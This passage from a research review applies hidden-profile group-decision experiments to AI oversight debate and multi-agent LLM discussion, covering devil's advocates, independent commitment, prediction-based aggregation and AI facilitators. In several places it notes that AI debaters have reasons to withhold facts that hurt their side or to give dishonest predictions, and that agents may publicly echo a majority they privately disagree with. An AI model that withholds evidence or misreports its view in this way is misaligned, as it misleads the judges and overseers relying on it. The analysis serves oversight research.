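Advocacy brought out more shared and private facts, and its advantage in private facts grew with practice. But groups solved only 7% of the hidden profiles, with no significant difference between the two procedures. With 14 groups per procedure, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect on decisions, so it could have missed some benefit or harm from advocacy.

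Members' initial preferences predicted the outcome much better than the discussion did. In 64 of the 84 hidden profile decisions, all three members started out preferring the same wrong option. Greitemeyer and colleagues set aside three decisions in which every member preferred a different option. In 74 of the other 81 (91%), the group chose what most or all of its members had preferred at the start. In all six correct decisions, at least one member had favoured the right option from the start. The amount of private information a group discussed did not predict how good its decision was.

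Greitemeyer and colleagues think members undervalued facts that contradicted their first choice, as readers of complete transcripts do. The videotapes show that members followed the instruction to argue independently of their preferences, so they were not simply bargaining over those preferences.

But the new evidence members heard was also fairly weak. In the three hidden profiles, advocacy groups mentioned about 43% of the private facts. A member who remembered everything they had read and heard would know about 5.6 strengths and 3 drawbacks of the best option, a net score of 2.6. For the tempting wrong option, they would know 6 strengths and 3.7 drawbacks, a net score of 2.3. This count treats all facts as equally important and equally likely to come up. Groups may have skipped some neutral facts and mentioned more of the useful ones, but an open-minded member could still have found the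 choice close.

### Why the advocates swapped options

Greitemeyer and colleagues rotated the roles to stop members from identifying with one option and to give every fact a chance of coming up. A member who argues for the same option throughout will never mention a private fact that counts against it.

Their own task shows how much information a fixed role can keep from the group. Each of the three members privately held three of the best option's nine strengths and two of the tempting option's six drawbacks. The table compares what the group could hear from fixed and rotating advocates, assuming perfect memory and unlimited time.

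| Strengths minus drawbacks | Best option | Second-best option | Tempting option |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each member reads | 3 − 3 = 0 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Everything fixed advocates would mention | 3 − 3 = 0 | 4 − 3 = 1 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| Everything rotating advocates would mention | 9 − 3 = 6 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 6 = 0 |

With fixed roles, only the best option's advocate has a reason to mention its strengths, and that member knows just three of them, so the other six stay hidden. The tempting option's advocate also withholds two of that option's drawbacks. Somebody who heard everything the advocates were willing to say would still choose the wrong option. Oversight debate normally uses fixed roles, so it would have the same problem if the debaters held different facts.

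### Experienced board members

Students may not represent people who make group decisions for a living. In *Quality of group decisions by board members*, Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021) gave a similar hidden profile task to 141 managing and supervisory board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. Groups of three had to choose a manager from three candidates.

In some groups, each member drew a card naming a candidate and presented what they remembered about that person. This advocacy procedure was milder than arguing for one side, because members had to mention both strengths and drawbacks. Other groups filled in a table of each candidate's strengths and drawbacks. The results of the two procedures did not differ significantly, and the researchers combined them.

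Only eight of the 42 groups that reached a decision chose the best candidate, three of the 21 with a procedure and five of the 21 without one. That difference could easily be chance, and the comparison is imperfect because the procedure depended on which regional meeting a member attended. When at least two members of a group initially preferred the same candidate, the group chose that candidate 83% of the time.

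Groups with a procedure rated themselves higher on weighing the pros and cons (6.0 out of 7, compared with 5.4), but their decisions were no better. A structured discussion can apparently feel more careful without being more accurate.

### Groups that start out divided

Real differences of opinion have produced better results. Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, asked groups of three to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Groups whose members agreed at the start never chose the best candidate. Groups with one dissenter chose that candidate 5% of the time, and groups in which all three members disagreed did so 50% of the time.

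These figures do not show that disagreement itself helped. If three members each prefer a different candidate out of three, one of them must already prefer the best. The group may have done better because that member proposed the right answer.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, separated the two explanations by adding a fourth candidate. Students read about four applicants for a job as an airline pilot and privately wrote down their favourite. The researchers used these answers to form groups of three with particular mixes of preferences, and analysed 135 groups.

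| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| Everyone has all the facts (no hidden profile) | 100% |
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 7% |
| Two prefer one wrong candidate, the third prefers another | 28% |
| Each prefers a different wrong candidate | 25% |
| Two prefer the same wrong candidate, the third prefers the best | 65% |
| Two prefer different wrong candidates, the third prefers the best | 59% |

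The third and fourth rows are the most informative, because nobody in those groups began with the right answer. Of these 46 groups, 12 found it, compared with 2 of the 28 groups that started by agreeing on a wrong candidate. The difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.044), so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Having one member who favoured the best candidate helped much more, raising the success rate to 26 of 42.

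That member had no better information than the others, and the group could prove the member's case only by combining facts from all three members. A vote on the first preferences would never have chosen the best candidate in these groups, while picking one member's preference at random would have done so a third of the time.

Disagreement gave the members a reason to keep talking. Divided groups discussed the candidates for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that started in agreement. Members of one agreeing group mentioned no facts and just compared preferences, then chose the candidate they all liked.

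Divided groups also talked more about the best candidate, even when nobody had preferred that person at first, and this statistically accounted for their better decisions. Longer discussions alone may not produce the same benefit. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which groups exchanged more information without deciding better, and suggest that disagreement also makes members less one-sided about which facts they repeat.

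These results conflict with those of Stasser and Titus, whose "conflict" groups did no better than the others in the original mock election. Stasser and Titus gave members facts meant to divide them, but only about a quarter of the groups ended up with the intended preferences. The intended split was also two against two, and a group divided that way may behave differently from one with a lone dissenter.

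The Dutch boards are harder to reconcile with the pilot experiment. In 16 boards, exactly one member initially preferred the best candidate, and only two of those boards chose that person. None of the seven boards whose members all preferred different candidates chose the best one. The members talked for about 11 minutes on average, and nobody told them explicitly that their information differed. The students in the pilot experiment knew that their information differed and had no time limit. Disagreement may help only when people have enough time and some awareness that others know different things.

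The gap between assigned and real opposition is also hard to measure by comparing experiments. In the advocacy study, most groups started out unanimously wrong. The pilot task steered people less strongly toward a single wrong choice. In a separate test of it, first preferences split fairly evenly among the three wrong candidates, and 11% of readers already preferred the best. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) compared the two kinds of opposition more directly, in groups drawn from 201 employees and managers. Real disagreement countered the groups' tendency to seek information that supported their favoured option better than a devil's advocate did. But this measured what people wanted to read, not whether they decided correctly.

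### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, gave assigned and sincere dissenters the same script, so worse arguments could not be the reason if the assigned dissenters were less effective. She describes two experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

In the first, groups of four discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Partitions separated the members, and the experimenters had written every message the participants received. Everyone initially favoured a low award. In some groups, one of the other three appeared to argue for a high award, either because that was their opinion or because the experimenter had asked them to play devil's advocate.

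Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position, although they had read the same arguments.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether the devil's advocate's real beliefs mattered. Participants discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then suggested solutions. Some did not know the advocate's own view, some knew that it was the opposite of what the advocate was arguing, and some knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position. None of these versions significantly improved the number or quality of solutions, but a dissenter who had not been assigned a position did.

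Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone they know is playing a part, because they cannot persuade that person to change position and the role does not show the courage of standing alone. But her experiments measured thoughts and suggestions, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that more creative solutions are not necessarily better. Her participants also had no private facts to pool.

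A devil's advocate may also not try very hard. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, notes that someone in this role has little to gain from challenging the majority forcefully. This could not have affected Nemeth's dissenters, who followed a script, but it may well weaken the technique in real meetings.

Assigned opposition may still help when members already disagree. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey studied groups making repeated decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. Groups with both real differences of preference and a devil's advocate were less likely to keep putting money into a losing choice.

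### A judge with no seat in the group

In the advocacy experiment, the people playing the roles also made the decision, so after the nine minutes they could return to the option they had preferred all along. In oversight debate, the debaters have no vote, so a wrong answer cannot win just because both privately favour it.

The judge may also start without a preference to defend. Greitemeyer and colleagues report that when Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people a complete transcript of a discussion, most of those who had received no information beforehand chose the right candidate. Those readers, however, had every fact. A judge who counted only the facts mentioned in the advocacy groups would have given the best option a net score of about 1.5 and the tempting one about 2.1. Replacing the voters with an impartial judge would not have been enough, because too few of the private facts came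 out.

AI debaters should forget less than the students did and, unlike most devil's advocates, they are rewarded for arguing forcefully. But that reward also gives them a reason to withhold facts that hurt their side.

Judges also have good reason to treat an assigned objection differently from a voluntary one. Suppose a proposed solution is equally likely to be right or wrong, and a critic who is free to agree objects to 80% of wrong solutions and 20% of right ones. The objection alone raises the chance that the solution is wrong from 50% to 80%. If the critic must always object, the judge learns nothing from the objection itself and must rely on the critic's reasons. In the "open" debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, the critic may agree, so the judge can still learn from the fact that it objects.

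This does not explain Nemeth's second experiment, where participants discounted a devil's advocate even when they knew the advocate sincerely held the assigned position. It is also unclear whether her finding applies to a judge, who hears two assigned debaters and does not have to defend a position against either. In a study by Carro and colleagues, people who judged assigned AI debates corrected some of their mistakes. Instructions to dissent had mixed effects among AI agents with private facts.

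Developers could imitate the pilot experiment by asking several models the question first and choosing two that give different answers. If the models have read different documents, their disagreement may mean that one of them holds an important private fact. But in a hidden profile, every model may begin with the same wrong answer, leaving no real disagreement to use. Assigning one of them the other answer at least gives it a reason to search its own documents for supporting facts.

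## Committing independently before discussion

Developers who want two debaters that really disagree have to ask each model for its answer before it sees the other's. In any group, people who commit before they hear the others can't just copy them. Participants can commit to several different things, and the benefits and drawbacks depend on which they choose.

| What participants commit to | What it protects against | What it costs |
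|---|---|---|
| A verdict, recorded privately | Copying, because the group can still count the separate votes | People may defend their verdict against new facts |
| A verdict, announced to the others | Disagreement that nobody notices | Listeners may pay less attention to the facts that follow |
| A list of evidence, submitted before anyone speaks | Dropping facts that don't fit the view the group is forming | Space and time, and it doesn't catch deliberate omissions |
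| Opening arguments, written simultaneously | Fitting a case to what the opponent has already said | Neither side can reply until the next round |

The drawback in the top row may be large. In the experiment by Faulmüller and colleagues, only 25% of people who chose a candidate after reading one list found the best candidate after reading the rest, compared with 78% of those who read every list before choosing.

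### Announcing a preference

Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested what happens when group members hear each other's preferences at the start. The early experiments simulated a discussion. Jarrett (2010) explains in *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences* that participants read selected information about several job candidates, and some also learned which candidates the other members favoured. Everyone then received the other members' information. The researchers invented the preferences, which let them control what each participant heard.

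Participants who had not heard the others' preferences were more likely to solve the hidden profile. A memory test suggested that those who had heard them paid less attention to the new information, which statistically accounted for their worse decisions. The first two experiments ruled out two other explanations, that hearing the preferences made people build a defence of their own choice and that it gave them more to process. In the third experiment, hearing the preferences led to worse decisions even when another member favoured the right candidate.

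In the fourth experiment, 60 groups of three students met face to face to choose among three candidates. Groups again did worse if they began by exchanging preferences. Mojzisch told Jarrett that 90% of group discussions start this way.

In the experiment on hiring a pilot, groups did better when their members preferred different candidates. That finding and these results may be compatible, because the pilot experiment compared groups with different mixes of preferences, while Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt varied whether people knew the others' preferences before they heard the facts. Disagreement may help most when members discover it while discussing the evidence, rather than through an opening round of votes.

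### Why separate verdicts are not enough

Private verdicts avoid this loss of attention, but they don't bring private facts into the decision. In the earlier four-person example, each member sees 1 point for the right option and 3 for the wrong one, so the right option scores 1 − 3 = −2. All four therefore vote for the wrong option, even if they vote independently.

The scores add up to 4 × (−2) = −8 because the shared evidence, worth −3, is counted four times. Removing the three extra copies adds 3 × 3 = 9 points and brings the total to +1, which favours the right option.

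For *n* members and shared evidence worth *s*, the correct total is

sum of the scores − (*n* − 1) × *s*.

This calculation requires knowing *s*. Developers who gave the agents their documents know which documents every agent received, so they could estimate *s* by asking another copy of the model that has read only those. A committee chair usually has no such record, and some researchers have tried to infer what information is shared by asking people to predict one another's answers.

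### Answers that are more popular than expected

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, probably because they knew it as a large and historic city in the state. Those who said no probably also knew that the capital is Harrisburg.

The researchers also asked people to predict how others would vote. Those who answered "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree, while those who answered "no" expected to be in the minority. "No" therefore got more votes than people had predicted. Prelec and colleagues choose the answer that is more popular than predicted, which here is "no", the correct answer.

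"A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" proves that no method using only votes and confidence can always identify the correct answer, even with ideal voters. In the proof, voters know how many people would say yes if the answer were yes, and how many would if it were no. They treat their own vote as a clue about which is true. The table compares an invented version of the Philadelphia question with one asking whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. Before voting, the ideal voters think "yes" is 58% likely for Philadelphia and 33% likely for Columbia.

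| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Yes votes if the answer were yes | 95% | 67% |
| Yes votes if the answer were no | 67% | 17% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, although the right answers differ. Only the predictions distinguish the two questions.

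Across 490 real questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals and 14% on general knowledge. On the 290 questions where the researchers also measured confidence, the method made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence.

Questions about art prices showed the same double counting as the four-person example. People assume that expensive works are rare, and every vote reflects this assumption. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly putting the price above $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The new method in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a price high from 50% to about 25%.

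However, this method would not help the four-person group, because all four members vote for the wrong option. The right option gets no votes, so it can't be more popular than predicted. The method works only if private knowledge has changed at least some people's votes.

### Separating shared from private information

A private fact can affect numerical estimates even when it changes nobody's vote. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, Palley and Soll (2019) ask each person for an estimate and a prediction of the other people's average estimate. They call their method pivoting.

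Suppose four people want to know how often a coin lands heads. They all see the same 10 flips, 3 of which are heads, and each also sees 10 private flips, 6 of which are heads.

1. Each person has seen 9 heads in 20 flips and estimates 45%.
2. Each expects the others' private flips to come up heads 45% of the time, so they predict an average estimate of (30 + 45) / 2 = 37.5%.
3. The two answers reveal the rate in the shared flips: 2 × 37.5 − 45 = 30%.
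4. They also reveal the rate in the private flips: 2 × 45 − 30 = 60%.
5. Counting the shared flips once gives 3 + 24 = 27 heads in 50 flips, or 54%.

The calculation requires knowing how many flips were shared and how many private. A simpler version, called minimal pivoting, moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by the distance between them. In this example it gives 45 + 7.5 = 52.5%, which corrects most of the error.

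Palley's *Eliciting and Aggregating Forecasts When Information is Shared* describes one controlled experiment and two on real-world forecasts, and concludes that minimal pivoting can significantly outperform the average estimate. In an experiment with coins, Palley and Soll found that minimal pivoting tended to help most when the coin was close to fair and less when it nearly always landed on the same side. Rilling's *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes a stronger correction based on the same idea.

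Predictions can also supply the missing *s* in the four-person example. If members expect the others' private facts to cancel out, they predict an average score of −3, and the corrected total is +1. But if they assume everyone has read the same material, they predict −2, their own score. The corrected total is then −8 + 3 × 2 = −2, so the wrong option still wins.

These methods also depend on honest predictions. Prelec and colleagues note that someone could help an option win by predicting less support for it than they expect, and they suggest a scoring rule that rewards honesty. In oversight debate, that reward would have to outweigh a debater's reward for winning. Even with honest predictions, a judge gets a corrected answer but does not learn the private facts behind it.

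### Separate drafts in agent discussion

AI agents that answer in turn tend to refine the first agent's answer instead of offering their own. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, tried several ways to prevent this in groups of three Llama 3 agents answering StrategyQA questions, which require several steps of reasoning.

| Change to the discussion | Change in accuracy |
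|---|---|
| Every agent drafts an answer before reading the others' | +3.3 points |
| As above, but agents then see only one another's latest answers, without discussion | +7.4 points |
| Agents are told to be critical | +1.1 points |
| Agents share their reasoning but not their final answers | −6.4 points |

In the last row, hiding the answers made the agents less accurate. This appears to contradict Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, but the agents had no private facts to overlook, so they had less to gain from ignoring one another's preferences. Their final answers also became more alike, so hiding the answers didn't keep them independent. Kaesberg and colleagues attribute the gains from separate drafts to more varied answers, but variety can't be the whole explanation, because telling agents to be critical produced about as much variety as the best method with little gain in accuracy. The models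 are old and weak by current standards.

Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, compared three forms of discussion with a version in which agents never saw one another's messages. The agents, running on three small models, discussed 20 world events and forecast their effect on inflation. Their wording varied most when they did not interact, and all three forms of discussion reduced this variety by similar amounts. The study did not measure accuracy, and agents can use different words for the same facts.

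Hao and colleagues point out that answering separately also doesn't make agents statistically independent. Copies of one model can make the same mistake without communicating, so Batra and colleagues counted three copies as only about two independent voters even when the copies reconsidered alone. But separate first answers preserve the disagreement that a single round of discussion nearly eliminated in Shu's experiment.

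### Private answers and public statements

An agent's private answer can reveal disagreement that is missing from its public statements. Mansuri and colleagues asked agents for both in every round and told them nobody would see the private answer. The researchers do not claim that the private answers show what a model really believes.

Their mathematical model describes when a group can recover from a wrong majority. It uses three rates:

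- *c* is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- *a* is how often such an agent's private answer then changes to match.
- *γ* is how strongly visible disagreement moves agents towards the right answer, after subtracting moves in the wrong direction.

When nearly everyone is wrong, the few agents with the right answer gain support if

(1 − *c*) × *γ* > *c* × *a*, which is the same as *c* < *γ* / (*γ* + *a*).

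With *γ* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the group can recover as long as agents hide less than about 55% of their disagreement. If *a* rises to 0.9, the limit falls to 40%.

On HiddenBench, the further a group's *c* exceeded its limit, the less discussion helped. The researchers also controlled *c* directly in their own hidden profile task. Making agents always state the majority's answer nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. Making them always state their private answer helped GPT-4o-mini but none of the other three models, which had already been stating their private answers.

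The results for AI agents therefore support stating disagreement honestly, but the human experiments are evidence against opening a discussion with it. A group can follow both findings by exchanging facts before verdicts.

### Speaking first or second

Oversight debates can be sequential, where one debater reads the other's speech before replying, or simultaneous, where both write each round's speech without seeing the other's. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses simultaneous speeches to give both sides the same information and prevent a first-mover advantage.

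Speaking second seems to be an advantage because the last speaker can attack the other side's final argument without facing a reply. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found this advantage in sequential debates judged by Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran 290 debates for each pairing of models, and the second debater won significantly more than half the time in every pairing except one. The questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, so the study could not measure whether the advantage made verdicts less accurate.

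Kenton and colleagues could measure accuracy, and found no significant difference between sequential and simultaneous debates. The two studies used different judges and tasks, and an advantage for the second speaker need not change average accuracy. If the second speaker defends the right answer half the time, the advantage can add as many right verdicts as wrong ones.

People may favour whoever speaks first. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, human judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the 72 judgments where nobody deliberately tried to bias the judge, the gap was larger, at 75% against 32%. The direction of the bias may depend on the judge, so designers can't compensate by always giving the same side the last word.

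Simultaneous writing doesn't remove the bias either, since the judge still reads one speech first. But it lets researchers show the judge the same speeches in both orders, which makes little sense when one speech answers the other. Kenton and colleagues found that using both orders did not significantly change average accuracy and only slightly reduced its variation, so they recommend randomising the order. Randomising is enough for an experiment with many questions, but for a single important verdict, running an AI judge in both orders would show whether the verdict depends on the order.

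Simultaneous openings could also affect which facts come out. In the bridge example, the debater with the inspection report would have to decide whether to mention the crack before learning what its opponent knows. If it spoke second, it could wait to see whether the opponent knew about the crack. But a debater that already knows its opponent hasn't seen the report learns nothing by waiting, so simultaneous openings would make no difference. None of these experiments measured whether simultaneous openings bring out more private facts.

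### Evidence gathered with a verdict in view

A list of evidence is independent only if its author gathered the evidence independently. In *Who Makes the Decision?*, Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show how a verdict can influence a judge through the evidence, even when the judge never sees the verdict. They studied a system that looks for illegal Bitcoin transactions. A detector gives each transaction a risk score, an AI investigator collects evidence, and an AI judge decides whether to flag the transaction.

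The researchers first showed judges the same evidence with either a low or a high score. In 28 test cases where the facts clearly settled the answer, the system's usual judge, Llama 3.1 8B, followed a misleading score 96% of the time, compared with 16% for the larger Llama 3.1 70B. The prompt partly explains these results, because it told judges to match their verdicts to a risk level based on the score. A neutral prompt halved the score's effect on the smaller model. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) similarly warns that showing AI judges earlier scores compromises their independence.

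Hiding the score from the judge did not fix the problem, because the investigator had already seen it. Chaughule and colleagues took pairs of legitimate transactions, one with a high score and one with a low score, and could tell which was which from the evidence alone about 80% of the time. They used signs such as how many wallets the investigator had looked up and whether it had run out of steps. The score also shaped the system's searches for relevant rules, which found 14% of the rules that applied in the test cases, compared with 52% for searches based on the facts.

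An agent that learns the leading answer before it searches its documents may produce a biased list in the same way. A debater that knows which side it will argue has a reason to leave facts out. Developers could ask for the list before they assign sides or reveal anyone's answer.

### Commitments for debaters and judges

The best-supported procedure is for debaters to list their evidence before they know which side they will defend, then write their openings simultaneously. The support for listing evidence first is indirect because it comes from human committees, agent discussions and the Bitcoin system. Recording a verdict adds nothing once debaters have been told which side to defend.

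The evidence favours having judges read the whole debate and then vote separately, without seeing anyone else's verdict. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, talking to other judges did not help people. Those who talked to two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1% correct, a difference that could be due to chance. Among panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, a majority vote was right 53.8% of the time, against 44.0% when the panel had to agree.

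It is less clear whether judges should also record a verdict before the debate, since the evidence is mixed on whether this makes them cling to their first choice. Researchers who want to know what judges would have said without the debate can avoid this risk by asking a separate group of judges.

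## Procedures that draw out private facts

Listing evidence early protects it from the influence of other people's opinions, but this helps only if the list includes the fact that matters. Researchers have tried many ways of getting people and AI agents to mention what only they know. Simple instructions did little in human groups, and some better methods brought out more facts without improving decisions.

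### Rules that mostly failed

Before testing their advocacy procedure, Greitemeyer and colleagues reviewed earlier attempts to stop groups from dwelling on shared facts and found that four common-sense remedies had mostly failed.

| Rule | Problem it targets | Effect on the bias towards shared facts |
|---|---|---|
| Collect all the facts before stating preferences | Groups agree too early | None, or the bias grew |
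| Warn members that their information differs | Members assume everyone has read the same facts | None |
| Hold members accountable for the decision | Members make too little effort | None |
| Discuss by computer | A few people dominate the conversation | Mostly none, with one exception |

Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a test of the first rule. Stasser, Taylor and Hanna told groups to hold back their preferences and review all the facts, but the groups still favoured the shared ones.

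Under the sampling formula, such a rule can even increase the bias. Suppose an instruction raises each member's chance of mentioning a given fact from 10% to 30%. In a group of four, a private fact's chance of coming up rises by the same amount, but a shared fact's chance rises from 34% to 76%. The gap nearly doubles, but the group also hears three times as many private facts. A rule that fails to reduce the bias may therefore still be useful, because decision quality correlates more strongly with the number of private facts mentioned than with their share of the discussion.

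Warnings and accountability give members a reason to speak up, but a member who holds 15 facts still doesn't know which ones the others lack. Making the task more important may also slow the sharing of information, as it did in a study by Larson and colleagues.

Greitemeyer and colleagues also mention that making members aware of where to look for private facts worked as a remedy. They consider it hard to use in practice because hardly anyone on a real committee knows beforehand which facts are private. This is less of a problem for AI developers, who can log the documents each agent receives.

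### Known experts and norms of criticism

Groups can also learn who is likely to hold private facts on each subject. Stewart and Stasser studied this in 1995 by assigning members expert roles. *Is Your Team Using Its Biggest Resource?* (Baumann and Bonner, 2013) states that groups discuss information more thoroughly, weight it more appropriately and generally perform better when everyone knows who is expert at what. Members know whom to ask, and they have a reason to believe an expert's fact even when nobody else can confirm it.

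But this depends on experts wanting to help. In *Assigned experts with competitive goals withhold information in group decision making*, Toma, Vasiljevic and colleagues gave groups of three a hidden profile, assigned expert roles to the members of some groups, and told each group either to cooperate or to compete. Experts who were competing withheld information, as ordinary members did in Toma and Butera's experiment. An oversight debater with exclusive access to a document is in the same position as these competing experts.

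Changing what a group values can also help. In *Quality of decision making and group norms* (2001), Postmes, Spears and Cihangir compared groups with a norm of critical thought to groups with a norm of maintaining consensus. In both of their studies, only the critical norm improved decisions. Groups with a consensus norm placed more value on shared information, and how members valued information predicted the decision. The norms made no difference to people deciding alone, so they seem to affect how people treat facts in a group.

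Telling AI agents to be critical has produced smaller or less consistent benefits. Oversight debate requires debaters to criticise each other, but they do so to win, whereas the members of these groups were making a decision together.

### An AI facilitator that calls on quiet members

A facilitator can ask for facts during the discussion instead of relying on instructions at the start. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 281 groups of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event.

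Each member saw 14 or 15 of the 30 facts about the cities. With each favourable fact counted as +1 and each unfavourable one as −1, Eldoron scored 6 on the full evidence and Myloria scored 2. On every member's own sheet, however, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2.

Some groups had no help, and some read in an opening message that members might have different information and should share it. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o. The facilitators knew nothing about the cities and had instructions to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to track the pros and cons. GPT-4o wrote to the group about every 90 seconds and addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators.

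| Help | Facts mentioned, compared with no help | Groups whose mentioned facts favoured Eldoron | Groups that chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 60% | 31% |
| Message at the start | +1.3 | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | +0.4 | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | +2.9 | 63% | 23% |

Only the AI facilitator significantly increased the number of facts mentioned, by 2.9. It seems to have worked mainly by getting silent members to contribute. Every member added at least one new fact in 61% of the groups it facilitated, compared with 39% of groups without help. The main measure counted all distinct facts, so the extra ones were not necessarily private.

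Decisions did not improve. The differences in the last column could be due to chance, but a large benefit from the AI facilitator is unlikely, because a standard 95% interval for its effect runs from 23 points worse to 6 points better.

The third column shows that disclosure was only part of the problem. In the groups with an AI facilitator, the mentioned facts favoured Eldoron 63% of the time, yet only 23% of groups chose it. Forgetting is unlikely to explain this gap, because members could see their own facts and the written discussion throughout. Alsobay and colleagues quote Dennis's 1996 remark that leading a group to information does not make it think.

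Facts about Myloria, the tempting option, were more strongly associated with the choice than facts about Eldoron. The odds of choosing Eldoron over Myloria were about 1.5 times as high when the mentioned facts gave Eldoron one more point, and about 2.1 times as high when they gave Myloria one point fewer. These are only associations, since groups already turning against Myloria may have mentioned more of its drawbacks. But they suggest that a facilitator might do more good by asking what is wrong with the favourite than by asking for facts in general.

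### A facilitator that decides when to speak

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, did find better decisions. In their study, 138 groups of three each chose one of three candidates for a faculty job. Each group's members together held ten ratings for each candidate, four public and six private, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings.

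The facilitator, GPT-5, did not know the ratings. When someone posted a message, it scored three possible responses from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, nudging a quiet member, or playing devil's advocate when the group was agreeing too quickly. If the highest score was above 70, it wrote that response. In the group-level version, everyone saw the facilitator's message, while in the individual version, each member had a private facilitator.

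| Facilitator | Private facts mentioned about the best candidate, out of 6 | Groups that unanimously chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 15 of 46 (33%) |
| Individual | 1.9 | 26 of 46 (57%) |
| Group-level | 2.3 | 26 of 46 (57%) |

Both versions of the facilitator significantly improved the results, but only the group-level version significantly increased the number of private facts shared. Groups with individual facilitators did equally well while sharing hardly any more private facts, so something else must have helped. They repeated public facts about half as often, after adjusting for how much they discussed.

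Part of the improvement may come from greater agreement. A group succeeded only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so two correct votes counted as a failure. Groups with either facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously and sent roughly 60% more messages expressing agreement. A facilitator that persuaded the last member to join a correct majority would raise the score without bringing out any new facts. Scoring the groups by majority vote would help separate the effect of agreement from the effect of sharing more facts.

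The task was also easier than choosing a city. Each member's sheet pointed to a different one of the three candidates, so one member presumably began with the right answer. In the earlier experiment on hiring a pilot, groups with such a member did far better than groups without one. Córdova and colleagues also told participants exactly how to identify the best candidate and offered each a $1.50 bonus for a correct unanimous vote, while Alsobay and colleagues paid a flat fee. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell whether the devil's advocate, the better timing or the easier task made facilitation work.

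### Controlling a discussion among AI agents

*Consilience* applies the same idea to hidden profiles divided among AI agents. A controller decides what kind of message the group needs next but does not answer the question or supply any facts. Each round has five steps:

1. Every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is.
2. The system measures the group's uncertainty, disagreement, repetition, new evidence, length of discussion and premature agreement, and combines them into one score.
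3. The controller proposes an action. It can challenge the leading answer, ask an agent to explain a disagreement, request a fact nobody has shared, or invite a quiet agent to contribute evidence. Some versions can also end the discussion with a vote.
4. A check accepts the proposal or replaces it.
5. The system picks a speaker. Challenges and requests for explanation go to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and requests for evidence go to the agent that has spoken least.

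The check in step 4 comes with a mathematical guarantee. The system tries every available action on a copy of the discussion and measures the proposal's regret, meaning how much worse its resulting score is than the best alternative's. It compares this regret with a limit set by earlier discussions. With *n* earlier discussions and a permitted failure rate of *α*, the limit is the *k*-th smallest regret among them, where

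*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 earlier discussions and a 10% failure rate, *k* is 18. If the new discussion resembles the earlier ones, the controller's proposal will be within the limit at least 90% of the time. The system replaces a proposal that exceeds the limit with the action that has the least regret.

The guarantee applies only to the score from step 2, so it does not ensure a correct answer. It also covers each round separately, not a whole discussion. Replacing actions in early rounds can make later rounds less like the earlier discussions, which undermines the assumption behind the guarantee. The check also takes a lot of computation, because with four possible actions the system has to generate four versions of each round. By then it already knows which action scored best and could just choose that one.

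Even so, the method worked well on HiddenBench. Across 12 models, groups whose controller followed simple rules were right 83% of the time, compared with about 27% for agents speaking in a fixed order and 70% for models that received every fact without discussion. The guarantee contributed little, since the rule-based controller averaged 82% on the same models without the check. This comparison is rough because the scores with the check appear to cover only 45 of the 65 tasks, as they are all multiples of 1/45.

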